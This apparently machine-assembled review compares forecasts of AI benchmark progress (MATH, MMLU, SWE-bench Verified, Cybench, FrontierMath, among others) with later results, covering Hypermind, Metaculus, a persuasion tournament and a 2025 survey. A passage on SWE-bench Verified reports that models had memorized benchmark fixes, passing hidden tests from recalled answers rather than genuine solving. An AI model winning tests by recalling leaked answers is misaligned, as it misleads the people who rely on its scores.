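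But a straight-line forecast required choosing a slope, and Steinhardt's figures were consistent with several. MMLU had gained 7.5 points between December 2021 and March 2022, and at that rate the score would reach 97.5% after a year. It had gained 11.1 points over the 14 months before that, and at that rate it would reach about 77%. Anyone who says that simple extrapolation would have worked on MMLU has to explain how a forecaster would have known which slope to use.

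### Checking the reasoning

A year later Steinhardt checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. His estimates of what had caused the gain on MATH were guesses, because OpenAI had revealed little about how it trained GPT-4.

| Source of improvement | Expected gain | Steinhardt's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing better among attempts | 8 points, perhaps 25 | About 10, but the rules excluded it |
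| More training on mathematics | About 5 | −1, because there was less of it |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps 10 | 8 |
| Training better suited to the model's size | About 4 | 4 |
| A larger model | A couple of points | 5, plus 2 from more data |

The gains that counted add up to 18 points, slightly less than the actual rise of 19.3.

Steinhardt had identified most of the right causes, but the 8 points for better reasoning came from a method he had not really considered. He had been thinking mainly of better prompts. The OpenAI team had GPT-4 solve practice problems and trained the model on the solutions with correct final answers. They meant only to teach it a tidy layout, but Steinhardt suspected that the training had also made it more accurate, because a similar technique had raised another model's score from 74% to 82% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

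He had also forgotten that larger models are usually trained on more data, and that a new record-holder can be worse than the old one in some respects. The OpenAI model was trained on only 1.5 billion tokens (pieces of words) of specialised mathematical text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion, although the OpenAI team thought their text was better filtered.

OpenAI's improved method of choosing among attempts would have raised the MATH record to about 80%, but the contest excluded the result because the method had used training data that the rules did not allow. Had it counted, the outcome would have been near Steinhardt's 70th percentile instead of his 41st. He would then have appeared to underestimate progress on both benchmarks, even though his view of AI would have been the same.

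His reasoning about MMLU was more accurate. He had expected most of the gain to come from general improvements to language models, and it did. GPT-4 achieved its official score without step-by-step prompting or a system for looking up facts. Ways to raise the score further were publicly known, but nobody had formally documented their results on MMLU, so they could not affect the record.

On MATH, he expected the biggest gain from a source that ended up not counting, and a technique he had overlooked made up for it. His accuracy may have been luck, or it may have come from considering five plausible improvements, since a forecast based on several can still be accurate when one of them fails. Two outcomes are too few to decide between these explanations or to establish that he was well calibrated, as he acknowledged. Both results landed near the middle of his distributions, but we would also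 expect that if the distributions were too wide, and his 80% interval for MATH spanned 35 points.

### Metaculus and Hypermind in the second year

Metaculus had copied the contest's questions, and its *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* states that the Metaculus version should resolve the same way as Hypermind's. In July 2022 the Metaculus crowd was slightly more optimistic than Steinhardt on both benchmarks. Steinhardt judged that Metaculus had done slightly better overall, because his larger error was on MMLU, where he had been too pessimistic.

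Hypermind's crowd did worse than Steinhardt, even though its second round stayed open until 14 August, almost a month after he had registered his forecast. In July its median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, which he had publicly called too low because combining Chinchilla and Minerva would already beat it. Google's Flan-PaLM reached 75.2% by October, and GPT-4's 86.4% was far outside the crowd's final distribution. On MATH, Hypermind's July median of 64.1% was also too low, but Steinhardt thought its final forecast was better than his own because it was narrower and still contained the result.

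It is unclear why the Hypermind crowd was so far off on MMLU after being wrong in the same direction the year before. One contestant thought that Hypermind's traders were less informed, and wondered whether some had left old forecasts in place. The contestant had known GPT-4's MMLU score for months before OpenAI published it, and so had stayed out of the MMLU question. Other readers argued that people with inside knowledge should bet, since forecasting markets are meant to be accurate. The contestant replied that employees and testers owe secrecy to the company that trusted them.

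Steinhardt trailed the Hypermind crowd in 2021 but beat it on MMLU in 2022. He attributed part of the general improvement in experts' forecasts to effort, because the earlier opinions had come up in hallway conversations, while the later ones were formal predictions with a small reward for accuracy. Experts who volunteer a forecast may also be better at forecasting than those who don't.

The crowd's last forecasts before the 2023 questions closed are a poor measure of foresight. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* gives a final median of 86.6% for MMLU, which was almost exactly right, but GPT-4's score was public by then. On MATH, the crowd had moved away from the correct answer. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* gives a final median of 76.3% and a lower quartile of 70.7%, both above the result of 69.6%.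 Some forecasters may have expected OpenAI's excluded result to count.

### The questions for 2024 and 2025

No official MATH result for June 2024 or June 2025 seems to be public. Metaculus lists a result only for June 2023. For the two later dates, it shows the crowd's median forecasts of 91.1% and 96.8%.

Other results are enough to judge the original forecasts, because a record can't fall. In 2021 the crowd predicted 31% on MATH for June 2024 and 52% for June 2025. By June 2023 the record was already more than twice the 2024 forecast. A separate Metaculus question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. If that score also satisfies the contest's rules, the 2025 forecast was at least 42.8 points too low. Developers have reported higher scores, such as 97.3%, but on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset, so those would not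 settle the original question.

Even the forecasters who did well in 2023 underestimated later progress. In July 2022, the Metaculus median forecast for MATH in June 2025 was 88% accuracy, a failure rate of 12%. By January 2025, the actual failure rate was 5.2%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in 2022, also gave low probabilities to the scores that systems later reached on MATH and MMLU.

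The 2024 result for MATH would also have raised the question of whether models may use tools. In August 2023 a paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. Commenters on Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether this should count, since the rules that Metaculus had copied did not mention calculators. One commenter, who had helped collect the human scores, said that the people tested had worked without calculators and that a short program can solve many competition problems by trying every possible answer. Another thought it made little sense to forbid a machine from using software that runs on the same hardware.

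In July 2022, the Metaculus crowd expected a score of 88% on MMLU in June 2024 and 93% in June 2025. The closest thing to an official outcome is the resolution of another Metaculus question about MMLU, isinlor's *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* (2020). It resolved as 20 June 2025, ten days before the contest's final deadline.

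## Two large tournaments: Metaculus from 2019 and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The Hypermind contest produced too few results to show whether forecasters habitually underestimate AI progress or made one bad guess about language models. Two larger tournaments provide more evidence. One included dozens of questions about AI and related trends, and the other compared generalist forecasters with specialists.

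### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus. The 111 questions covered periods of six months to more than six years, and 69 of them had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked whether the crowd's final forecasts on those 69 were too high or too low.

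Prieto found the percentile of the crowd's distribution at which each result fell. A high percentile meant that progress had been faster than the crowd expected. Some language benchmarks use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. He reversed those so that a high percentile always meant fast progress. If the crowd were unbiased and well calibrated, the percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100 and would average about 50.

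Over all 69 questions, Prieto found no evidence of bias. But the questions covered four quite different things, and the errors ran in opposite directions. Prieto published the figures for each question, which give these averages:

| Category | Questions | Average percentile of the results | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 63 | 52 to 74 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37 | 21 to 54 |
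| Computing power | 10 | 24 | 8 to 40 |
| Number of papers published | 17 | 23 | 13 to 32 |

The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and of research papers. It may also have overestimated the economic indicators, such as technology companies' share of the stock market, but the interval for those indicators includes 50.

The 32 questions cover only 13 benchmarks and indices, because many were about the same benchmark on different dates. This makes the evidence about benchmarks weaker than 32 independent questions would provide. The interval treats them all as independent and still only just excludes 50. But three of the benchmark results were at the very bottom of the range forecasters could choose from, so they counted as zero even when the crowd had put much of its probability close by. Without those three, the average is 69.

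Prieto has doubts about concluding that AI advances quickly on tests while its effects on the world lag behind, because some of the other measures have little to do with AI. Several of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers published in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field.

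Some of the largest errors also had causes outside AI. For January 2022, the crowd expected a dollar to buy almost three times as much graphics-chip performance as it did. Prieto blames a price spike caused by pandemic shortages and cryptocurrency mining. The crowd expected Google's parent company, Alphabet, to be worth $1.84 trillion in February 2023, but the stock market fell and it was worth $1.05 trillion.

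### Small errors on benchmarks

The Metaculus benchmark forecasts were wrong by far less than Hypermind's forecast for MATH, which was 37.6 points too low. Among the Metaculus benchmarks scored out of 100, the largest underestimate was 5.3 points. Most were older tests of vision and language on which records were rising slowly. On SQuAD 2.0, which asks questions about passages from Wikipedia, the crowd expected a record of 90.74% in June 2021 and the result was 90.94%. The crowd's distribution was so narrow that this 0.2-point error put the result at the 88th percentile.

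In February 2021, the crowd was confident about COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs, because it expected hardly any change by June. It put half its probability between 57.3 and 57.6. About a month after forecasting closed, a new paper beat the record, and the question resolved at 58.7. Prieto did not find the jump surprising, given the trend over several years. On other questions, he suspected that forecasters had lowered their expectations as months passed without a new result.

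This kind of overconfidence can look like pessimism about AI. Since a record can't get worse, a narrow forecast centred on the current record can only be wrong by predicting too little progress. But the records on WikiText-103 and WikiSQL, two language benchmarks, also barely moved before June 2021, and the crowd's narrow forecasts for them earned two of the highest scores in the tournament.

The underestimates were largest on the questions that resolved soonest. For benchmark questions that resolved in June 2021, four to nine months after forecasting closed, the average result was at the 77th percentile. The average was at the 65th for January 2022 and the 47th for February 2023, nearly two years ahead. Leaving out the three results at the bottom of the range changes the last two figures to 73 and 58, but the averages still fall. With only 10 or 11 questions for each date, the pattern could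 be chance, but it would make sense if forecasters stay too close to the current record over a few months and expect more movement over two years.

Forecasters sometimes expected too much progress. The SQuAD record of 90.94% was surprisingly high in 2021, but it still stood in February 2023, by which time the crowd had expected 91.85%.

### Time to resolution and crowd size

Prieto also measured accuracy with a logarithmic score, where zero is the score for spreading probability evenly over the allowed range. The crowd averaged 0.701 when forecasting closed, and about 70% of its forecasts scored above zero. The average across all resolved Metaculus questions with numerical answers was 2.17. That comparison is a little unfair to the tournament, because many of its questions closed a year or more before they resolved, which is unusual on the site.

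Forecasters had done better on an earlier series of AI questions on Metaculus. That group, a mix of the site's best performers and AI safety experts, had an average score of 1.766 on 11 numerical questions and showed no sign of bias. Prize money evidently didn't guarantee better forecasts in the later tournament, though its questions may have been harder.

Prieto did not find that accuracy fell as forecasters looked further ahead, but his data do not rule out a large loss of accuracy over a year. His 95% interval for the effect of one more day ran from −0.002 to 0.002. Over a year, that amounts to 0.73 points in either direction, which is more than the crowd's average score.

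Questions with more forecasters did not have more accurate forecasts either. Each question had between about 25 and 100 forecasters, and Prieto suggests that at that size an extra person adds very little accuracy. These questions can't show the difference between one forecaster and 25, which could be measured in the second tournament.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people (80 superforecasters and 89 subject experts) to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other, and whether those who forecast the near future well held different views about the distant future.

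*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions online in separate groups. Finally, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated the questions again before each person submitted a last forecast. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, so lack of effort is a less plausible explanation for poor forecasts than it was for the Hypermind contestants.

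By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of them were about AI performance on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the International Mathematical Olympiad. QuALITY asks multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. The Olympiad is the leading mathematics competition for school students, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

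| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every question, but they too gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. If the four outcomes were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the outcomes were certainly related, as Hypermind's two misses were, because better language models help with all four.

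### Why the groups were level overall

Despite this difference on AI, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over the 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

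The climate questions help explain why the two groups scored about the same. Both were too optimistic about green technology, especially the experts. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

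The superforecasters expected slower technological change than the experts did in both climate and AI. This made their forecasts more accurate on climate but less accurate on AI, so accuracy averaged over both fields is a poor guide to whose forecast of an AI benchmark to trust.

### Individuals and simple baselines

Over the 38 questions, individual participants did no better on average than two simple baselines, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events, which did not occur, or about quantities that change slowly and tend to keep following their trend.

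An invented example shows how such a mixture can hide skill. Suppose a tournament has 36 questions on which little changes and four on which a lot does. On the slow questions, the no-change forecast misses by 0.2 units on average and a human forecaster by 0.5. On the fast ones, the no-change forecast misses by 3 and the human by 2. The human is better at predicting large changes, but has a higher average error over all 40 questions, 0.65 compared with 0.48 for the no-change forecast.

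The participants' forecasts for MATH fit this description. The experts' median for 2024 was 80%, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The no-change forecast was Minerva's 50.3%, and the record had already reached 69.6% by mid-2023, so the experts' median was bound to be closer to the 2024 result. Losing to the no-change forecast over all 38 questions therefore doesn't mean that participants knew nothing about AI progress.

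Trend extrapolation would not have helped much on MATH either. Before Google published Minerva's score at the end of June 2022, the record had stayed near 7% for over a year, so extrapolation would have predicted about 7% for 2024. A few days later, a straight line through the old and new records would have predicted a score well above 100%. The method works well for the price of a mature technology, which changes little from month to month, but badly for a benchmark whose record had risen mainly in one leap.

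Still, comparison with the baselines showed that most participants departed from the no-change forecast without correctly predicting which of the 38 questions would move. The practical lesson is to start from the baseline and depart from it only for a specific reason, such as a known improvement that nobody has yet applied to the benchmark.

### What the median added

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. If accuracy followed a bell curve, that would move a typical forecaster from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

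A median helps when people err in different directions. Suppose five people predict scores of 40%, 60%, 70%, 85% and 95% on a benchmark. If the result is 70%, their average error is 16 points but the median is exactly right. If the result is 95%, their average error and the median's error are both 25 points. The median doesn't help in that case because nobody guessed too high to offset the low guesses.

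The AI questions in this tournament were closer to the second case. Both groups tended to forecast too low. Taking the median, even after adding more forecasters with the same view, would have removed individual errors but not the pessimism that most forecasters shared.

### Why superforecasters did worse on AI

Some superforecasters may not have heard about Google's Minerva result when they made their forecasts. In the first round, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above the score Minerva had just achieved. First-round forecasts were due at about the time Google published that score, so Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better only because they heard about it in time. Some superforecasters may also have run out of time to update their forecasts.

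But the superforecasters had until October to hear the news, and some participants plainly did. One cited the Hypermind forecasters' error on MATH as a warning "to not underestimate future progress". The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts substantially between the rounds, but they still gave the eventual result less than half the probability that the experts did. Missing one paper also would not explain why they did worse than the experts on all four questions.

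Another possible cause is that the intervals were too narrow. A result should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile only 5% of the time. The 2024 results were not yet available when Steinhardt compared the groups in August 2023, so he used Metaculus' newer forecasts instead. The table shows how likely Metaculus forecasters thought it was that the results would exceed each group's 95th percentile.

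| Forecaster | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |

Both groups seem to have left too little room for fast progress. The superforecasters did worse even though their distributions were wider than the experts', so width alone can't explain the difference. Their main mistake was centring their distributions on scores that were too low, while the experts' was overconfidence. Steinhardt's median for MATH was almost the same as the experts', 80.7%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%, compared with their 95%. Metaculus gave only a 7% chance of a result above 97.5%. Steinhardt credited his wider interval to practice at calibration, since most novices underestimate how wide such an interval must be.

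A third explanation is that superforecasters applied base rates (how often something has happened in similar past cases) from slower fields. On questions about wars, elections or treaties, the status quo usually holds, and forecasters who built strong records by predicting this may expect the same of benchmarks. The climate results fit this explanation, because the same caution was right there. But enthusiasm among experts for their own fields would explain those results equally well, and no one has tested the two explanations against each other.

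Cotra and Piper (2023) report in *Language models surprised us* that both groups in the tournament expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Cotra expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025. Participants with low forecasts treated a pause in spending growth as normal. They argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that large companies were cutting back, and that a shortage of text would keep models small.

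The experts started with much higher cost forecasts and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. If Cotra is right about costs, the discussion made the experts' forecasts worse. One reader of the essay suspected groupthink among the superforecasters, who often seemed to defer to one another. Deferring to people with good track records is usually sensible, but it can spread an error when they earned those records forecasting other subjects.

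### Specialists after 2022

A recent review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), states that by the second year of Steinhardt's experiment machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The claim about researchers is hard to establish from what was known in 2023. The only forecasts by researchers that had resolved were Steinhardt's own two, and the tournament's experts had forecast scores for 2024 and 2030, which nobody could check yet. The same researchers had also made no formal forecasts the year before, so there was no earlier calibration to compare.

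The later results support the second half and favour experts over superforecasters on AI benchmarks. The experts gave the four outcomes an average probability of only 24.6%, however, so the results don't show that they were well calibrated. A forecaster choosing between the two groups in 2022 should have preferred the experts' medians and widened their distributions upwards.

### Benchmark accuracy and beliefs about risk

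The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would help show whose long-term forecasts to trust. But it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and the probabilities they gave to various catastrophes by 2100.

This result has the same weakness as the comparison between the groups, because the accuracy score combines forecasts about AI with forecasts about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Someone could forecast benchmarks very well and still have a mediocre overall score. Four closely related AI outcomes are also too few to identify the participants who understood AI best.

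The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, a wider relative gap than on any of the four tests that have resolved.

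## The 2025 survey: five benchmarks of coding, mathematics and computer use

By late 2024, forecasters could learn from the errors in earlier forecasts for MATH and MMLU, and had harder tests to forecast. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, and AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Respondents predicted the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, along with AI companies' revenue and a few other measures.

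Most of the 421 respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and social-media posts, so they were probably people who already followed AI. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in the field, though four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The group's median forecast was clearly too high on only one of the five benchmarks, although such a group might be expected to overestimate progress.

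### The five results

| Benchmark | Record when forecast | Median forecast | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |

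Two records have a second figure because OpenAI announced its o3 model about three weeks after the survey opened. o3's score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified did not count under the survey's rules, and the best eligible score at the end of December was 62%.

RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended engineering problems, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, set the scale so that the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the median score for skilled engineers given eight hours was 0.66 and the 90th percentile was 1.22. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had needed 128 half-hour attempts at each problem, with only the best counted, to reach about 0.6.

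The RE-Bench forecast looks almost perfect, but the question covered all seven problems and the result covers only five. The estimated maximum scores for single problems range from 1.25 to 2.53. The highest possible average over five problems is between 1.54 and 2.03, depending on which two are missing, so a score of 1.13 on five problems could correspond to a rather different score on all seven.

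SWE-bench Verified gives a system the code of a real Python project and a description of a problem, then checks the system's fix with hidden tests. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that annotators expected about 90% of the problems to take an engineer who knew the code less than an hour. Nearly half of all the problems come from one project, the web framework Django.

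Cybench has 40 tasks from four hacking competitions, in which teams race to find and exploit a weakness in a program. The fastest human team took 2 minutes on the easiest task and almost 25 hours on the hardest. FrontierMath has several hundred original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days.

OSWorld tests everyday computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document or updating a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts. Computer-science students completed 72.4% of its tasks. Epoch AI first recorded the 2025 result as 66.3% and called the forecast fairly close, but later corrected the result to 72.6%. The correction put the OSWorld forecast further off than the one for SWE-bench Verified and raised the number of benchmarks on which respondents had underestimated progress from one to two.

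Even so, the median forecast did much better than Hypermind's crowd had in 2022. Its skill relative to a no-change forecast ranged from 0.57 on Cybench to 0.98 on FrontierMath, while the crowd's was 0.13 on MATH and 0.41 on MMLU.

### Why the Cybench forecast was too low

Log-odds show how differently the respondents treated three benchmarks whose records started between about 25% and 55%.

| Benchmark | Expected rise in log-odds | Actual rise |
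|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| OSWorld | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.8 | 1.2 |

They expected the least progress on Cybench, where the record rose as much as on OSWorld and far more than on SWE-bench Verified.

Epoch AI identifies two likely causes of the Cybench error from the explanations a few dozen respondents gave for their forecasts. Some respondents wrote that the tasks were very hard, but did not extrapolate from past scores or explain how the difficulty led to the number they forecast. Many also expected companies not to disclose high scores.

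The argument about secrecy was reasonable, but secrecy keeps the record low only if every leading developer withholds its results, because one published score is enough to set a record. A forecaster who took the argument seriously should also have given a forecast with two peaks, one near the old record and one much higher, instead of lowering a single estimate.

Part of the error came from the survey's organisers, who had given the Cybench record as 35% instead of 45%. If respondents had expected the same rise of 1.1 log-odds from 45%, their median forecast would have been about 71%, which is off by 11 points instead of 20. This estimate assumes they reasoned from the starting score, which some evidently did not.

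### Why the SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high

On SWE-bench Verified, respondents gave better arguments but judged the timing less accurately. Some thought that fixing code suited reasoning models such as o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. Others pointed to competition between companies on this benchmark, which Anthropic often put first when announcing a model. A third group started from o3's 72%, argued that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve, and forecast scores near 90%.

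Epoch AI considers all of these arguments broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that the record stopped at 80.9%. But the S-curve argument has a weakness, because a record of 72% is already past the steepest part of the curve. With a ceiling of 90% to 95%, a forecast of 88% also meant that systems would solve nearly every solvable task. Progress was slowing by then. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* attributes the 80.9% score to Claude Opus 4.5.

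### Where the ceiling was

Faulty problems could have lowered the record score. Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty. They found 85 problems that none of the five best systems of mid-2025 had solved, checked 40 of these by hand and judged 14 to be invalid. Applying that rate to the other 45 gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark, and allowing for faults among problems that only one or two systems had solved raised it to 10%. They judged strictly because they wanted an upper bound.

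OpenAI's later audit found more faults, in about 82 of the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. Many of the tests require details that are not in the problem description. One imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails.

The highest achievable score is at least 87%, the share of problems that models had collectively solved in Epoch AI's runs. It may be higher, because a problem that no model has solved yet may still be solvable. That figure also predates a February 2026 upgrade to the testing software that, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, improved scores significantly.

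In June 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. The ceiling is therefore at least 95.5%, and faulty problems can't explain why the record stopped at 80.9% in 2025. The respondents were right that systems would soon reach 88%, but their timing was off by some months.

It is less clear what the newer scores measure. A model that scores 95.5% fails about 22 of the 500 problems, so it must pass at least 59 or so of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers thought extremely difficult or impossible. The reviewers may have been too harsh, but models may also have memorized the answers, because the projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a parameter from Django's release notes that the hidden tests required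 but the problem description did not spell out. When OpenAI probed three companies' models, all of them could reproduce fixes or problem descriptions from the benchmark.

This makes the ceiling hard to forecast. It may well be below 90% for a system that has never seen the answers, but it is higher for one that has. OpenAI has stopped reporting the score, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

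### The AI 2027 prediction

Some professional forecasters also overestimated progress, over a shorter period. *AI 2027*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence within a few years. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the best score by then was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1.

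The scenario forecast a 13-point gain, from 72% to 85%, within a few months, but the actual gain was 2.5 points. The 72% starting point may have been too high, since Binksmith and colleagues put the best single-attempt score at 70% in May 2025. Measured from 70%, the gain was 4.5 points, still well short of the forecast. The record was still below 85% at the end of the year.

This was the scenario's least accurate prediction about a standard benchmark, but it made almost no others, because most of its other numbers concerned computing power, revenue and the speed of research. AI Futures Project estimates that, across all the scenario's quantitative predictions, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. That figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, and counting all 15 equally gives an average of 75%.

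AI Futures Project staff also entered the survey, and the group reports that three of them finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did especially well on Cybench, where the crowd had been too cautious, and did worse where they overestimated progress, on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench. They seem to have been about equally optimistic across the benchmarks, which helped them where progress was fast.

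### How much o3 helped

The FrontierMath forecast of 40% missed by less than a percentage point because errors in opposite directions happened to cancel. Among respondents who answered before o3 was announced, the median was roughly 10%, about 30 points too low. The model's score of 24% passed that median before the end of 2024, a year early. Among those who answered after the announcement, the median was about 10 points too high. About a third of the ranked forecasters answered before the announcement and two thirds after it.

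Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* put the same questions to a smaller crowd of between 8 and 15 people per benchmark. By February 2025, their forecast for FrontierMath was 65.7%, which was 25 points too high. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of the larger survey's respondents on Cybench (70.3%) and OSWorld (70.8%), and slightly less accurate on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified.

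Epoch AI's reviewer made a similar mistake and explained it. He had reasoned that a system able to handle undergraduate and graduate problems might score 75%, because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level. But a problem's level doesn't fully determine whether a system gets it right, partly because systems can guess some answers from an informal argument without a full solution. The reviewer also thought he had read too much into o3's large improvement.

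The increase was probably smaller than it looked, too. The 24% came from OpenAI's own test of o3, but the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose best measurement of o3 was 18.7%. Respondents were given the first kind of score and had to predict the second, which is usually somewhat lower.

### Why this crowd did better

The survey's short horizon helps explain the difference in accuracy from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants had to forecast two or three years ahead, but not the difference from Hypermind, whose contestants missed badly on MATH when forecasting less than a year ahead.

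Close attention to AI probably mattered more. Respondents predicted that a record of 24.5% would rise to 60% in a year, a kind of leap that few forecasters had considered likely in 2021. But within the group, people who expected more from AI did not forecast better. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected them sooner, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Nearly everyone in the survey followed the field, so the survey can't measure how much following it improved their forecasts.

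The timing of o3 is the best-supported explanation. Minerva's result came too late for Hypermind's contestants to use. o3's results were a comparable surprise, but they came while the 2025 survey was still open, and most respondents could take them into account. Those who answered before then made much the same error on FrontierMath as Hypermind's contestants had made on MATH. If the survey had closed in mid-December, before o3's results came out, its record would look a good deal worse.

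Luck may account for some of the rest. Epoch AI observes that scores on these five benchmarks tend to rise together, so a much faster or slower year could have made all the forecasts wrong. But the respondents' uncertainty was about right. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of their 80% credible intervals contained the result. However, only about 130 to 150 people gave usable intervals for each benchmark, and the OSWorld figure probably still uses the uncorrected result.

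### Revenue

The same people did worse at forecasting revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of their 80% intervals contained it. The Metaculus crowd was about as far off, at $16.3 billion.

As with Cybench, the survey supplied an outdated starting point. It gave the companies' revenue as $4.7 billion, using an August figure for OpenAI, when the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the old number explains roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had extrapolated two- or threefold growth.

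Revenue also has no upper limit, unlike a benchmark score, so a forecast can miss it by more. Respondents expected systems to fail 38% of the Cybench tasks, but the systems failed only 18%. That forecast was off by a factor of 2.1, about as bad in relative terms as the revenue forecast, which was off by a factor of 1.9. The benchmark forecasts were better as a group because of those for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and luck contributed a lot to one of those two.

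By contrast, *AI 2027* was far too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified but came close on OpenAI's annualised revenue, predicting $18 billion when the actual figure reached about $20 billion. It was written in April 2025, when several more months of sales data were available.

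## Forecasts of task length in 2026

By the end of 2025, systems had made much of the possible improvement on several of the survey's five benchmarks, and forecasters were paying more attention to time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR, the group behind RE-Bench, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), which estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

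Forecasters can extend a trend in task length beyond today's tests, which is part of its appeal. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of systems in 2035, because nobody has yet built benchmarks hard enough for them.

### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

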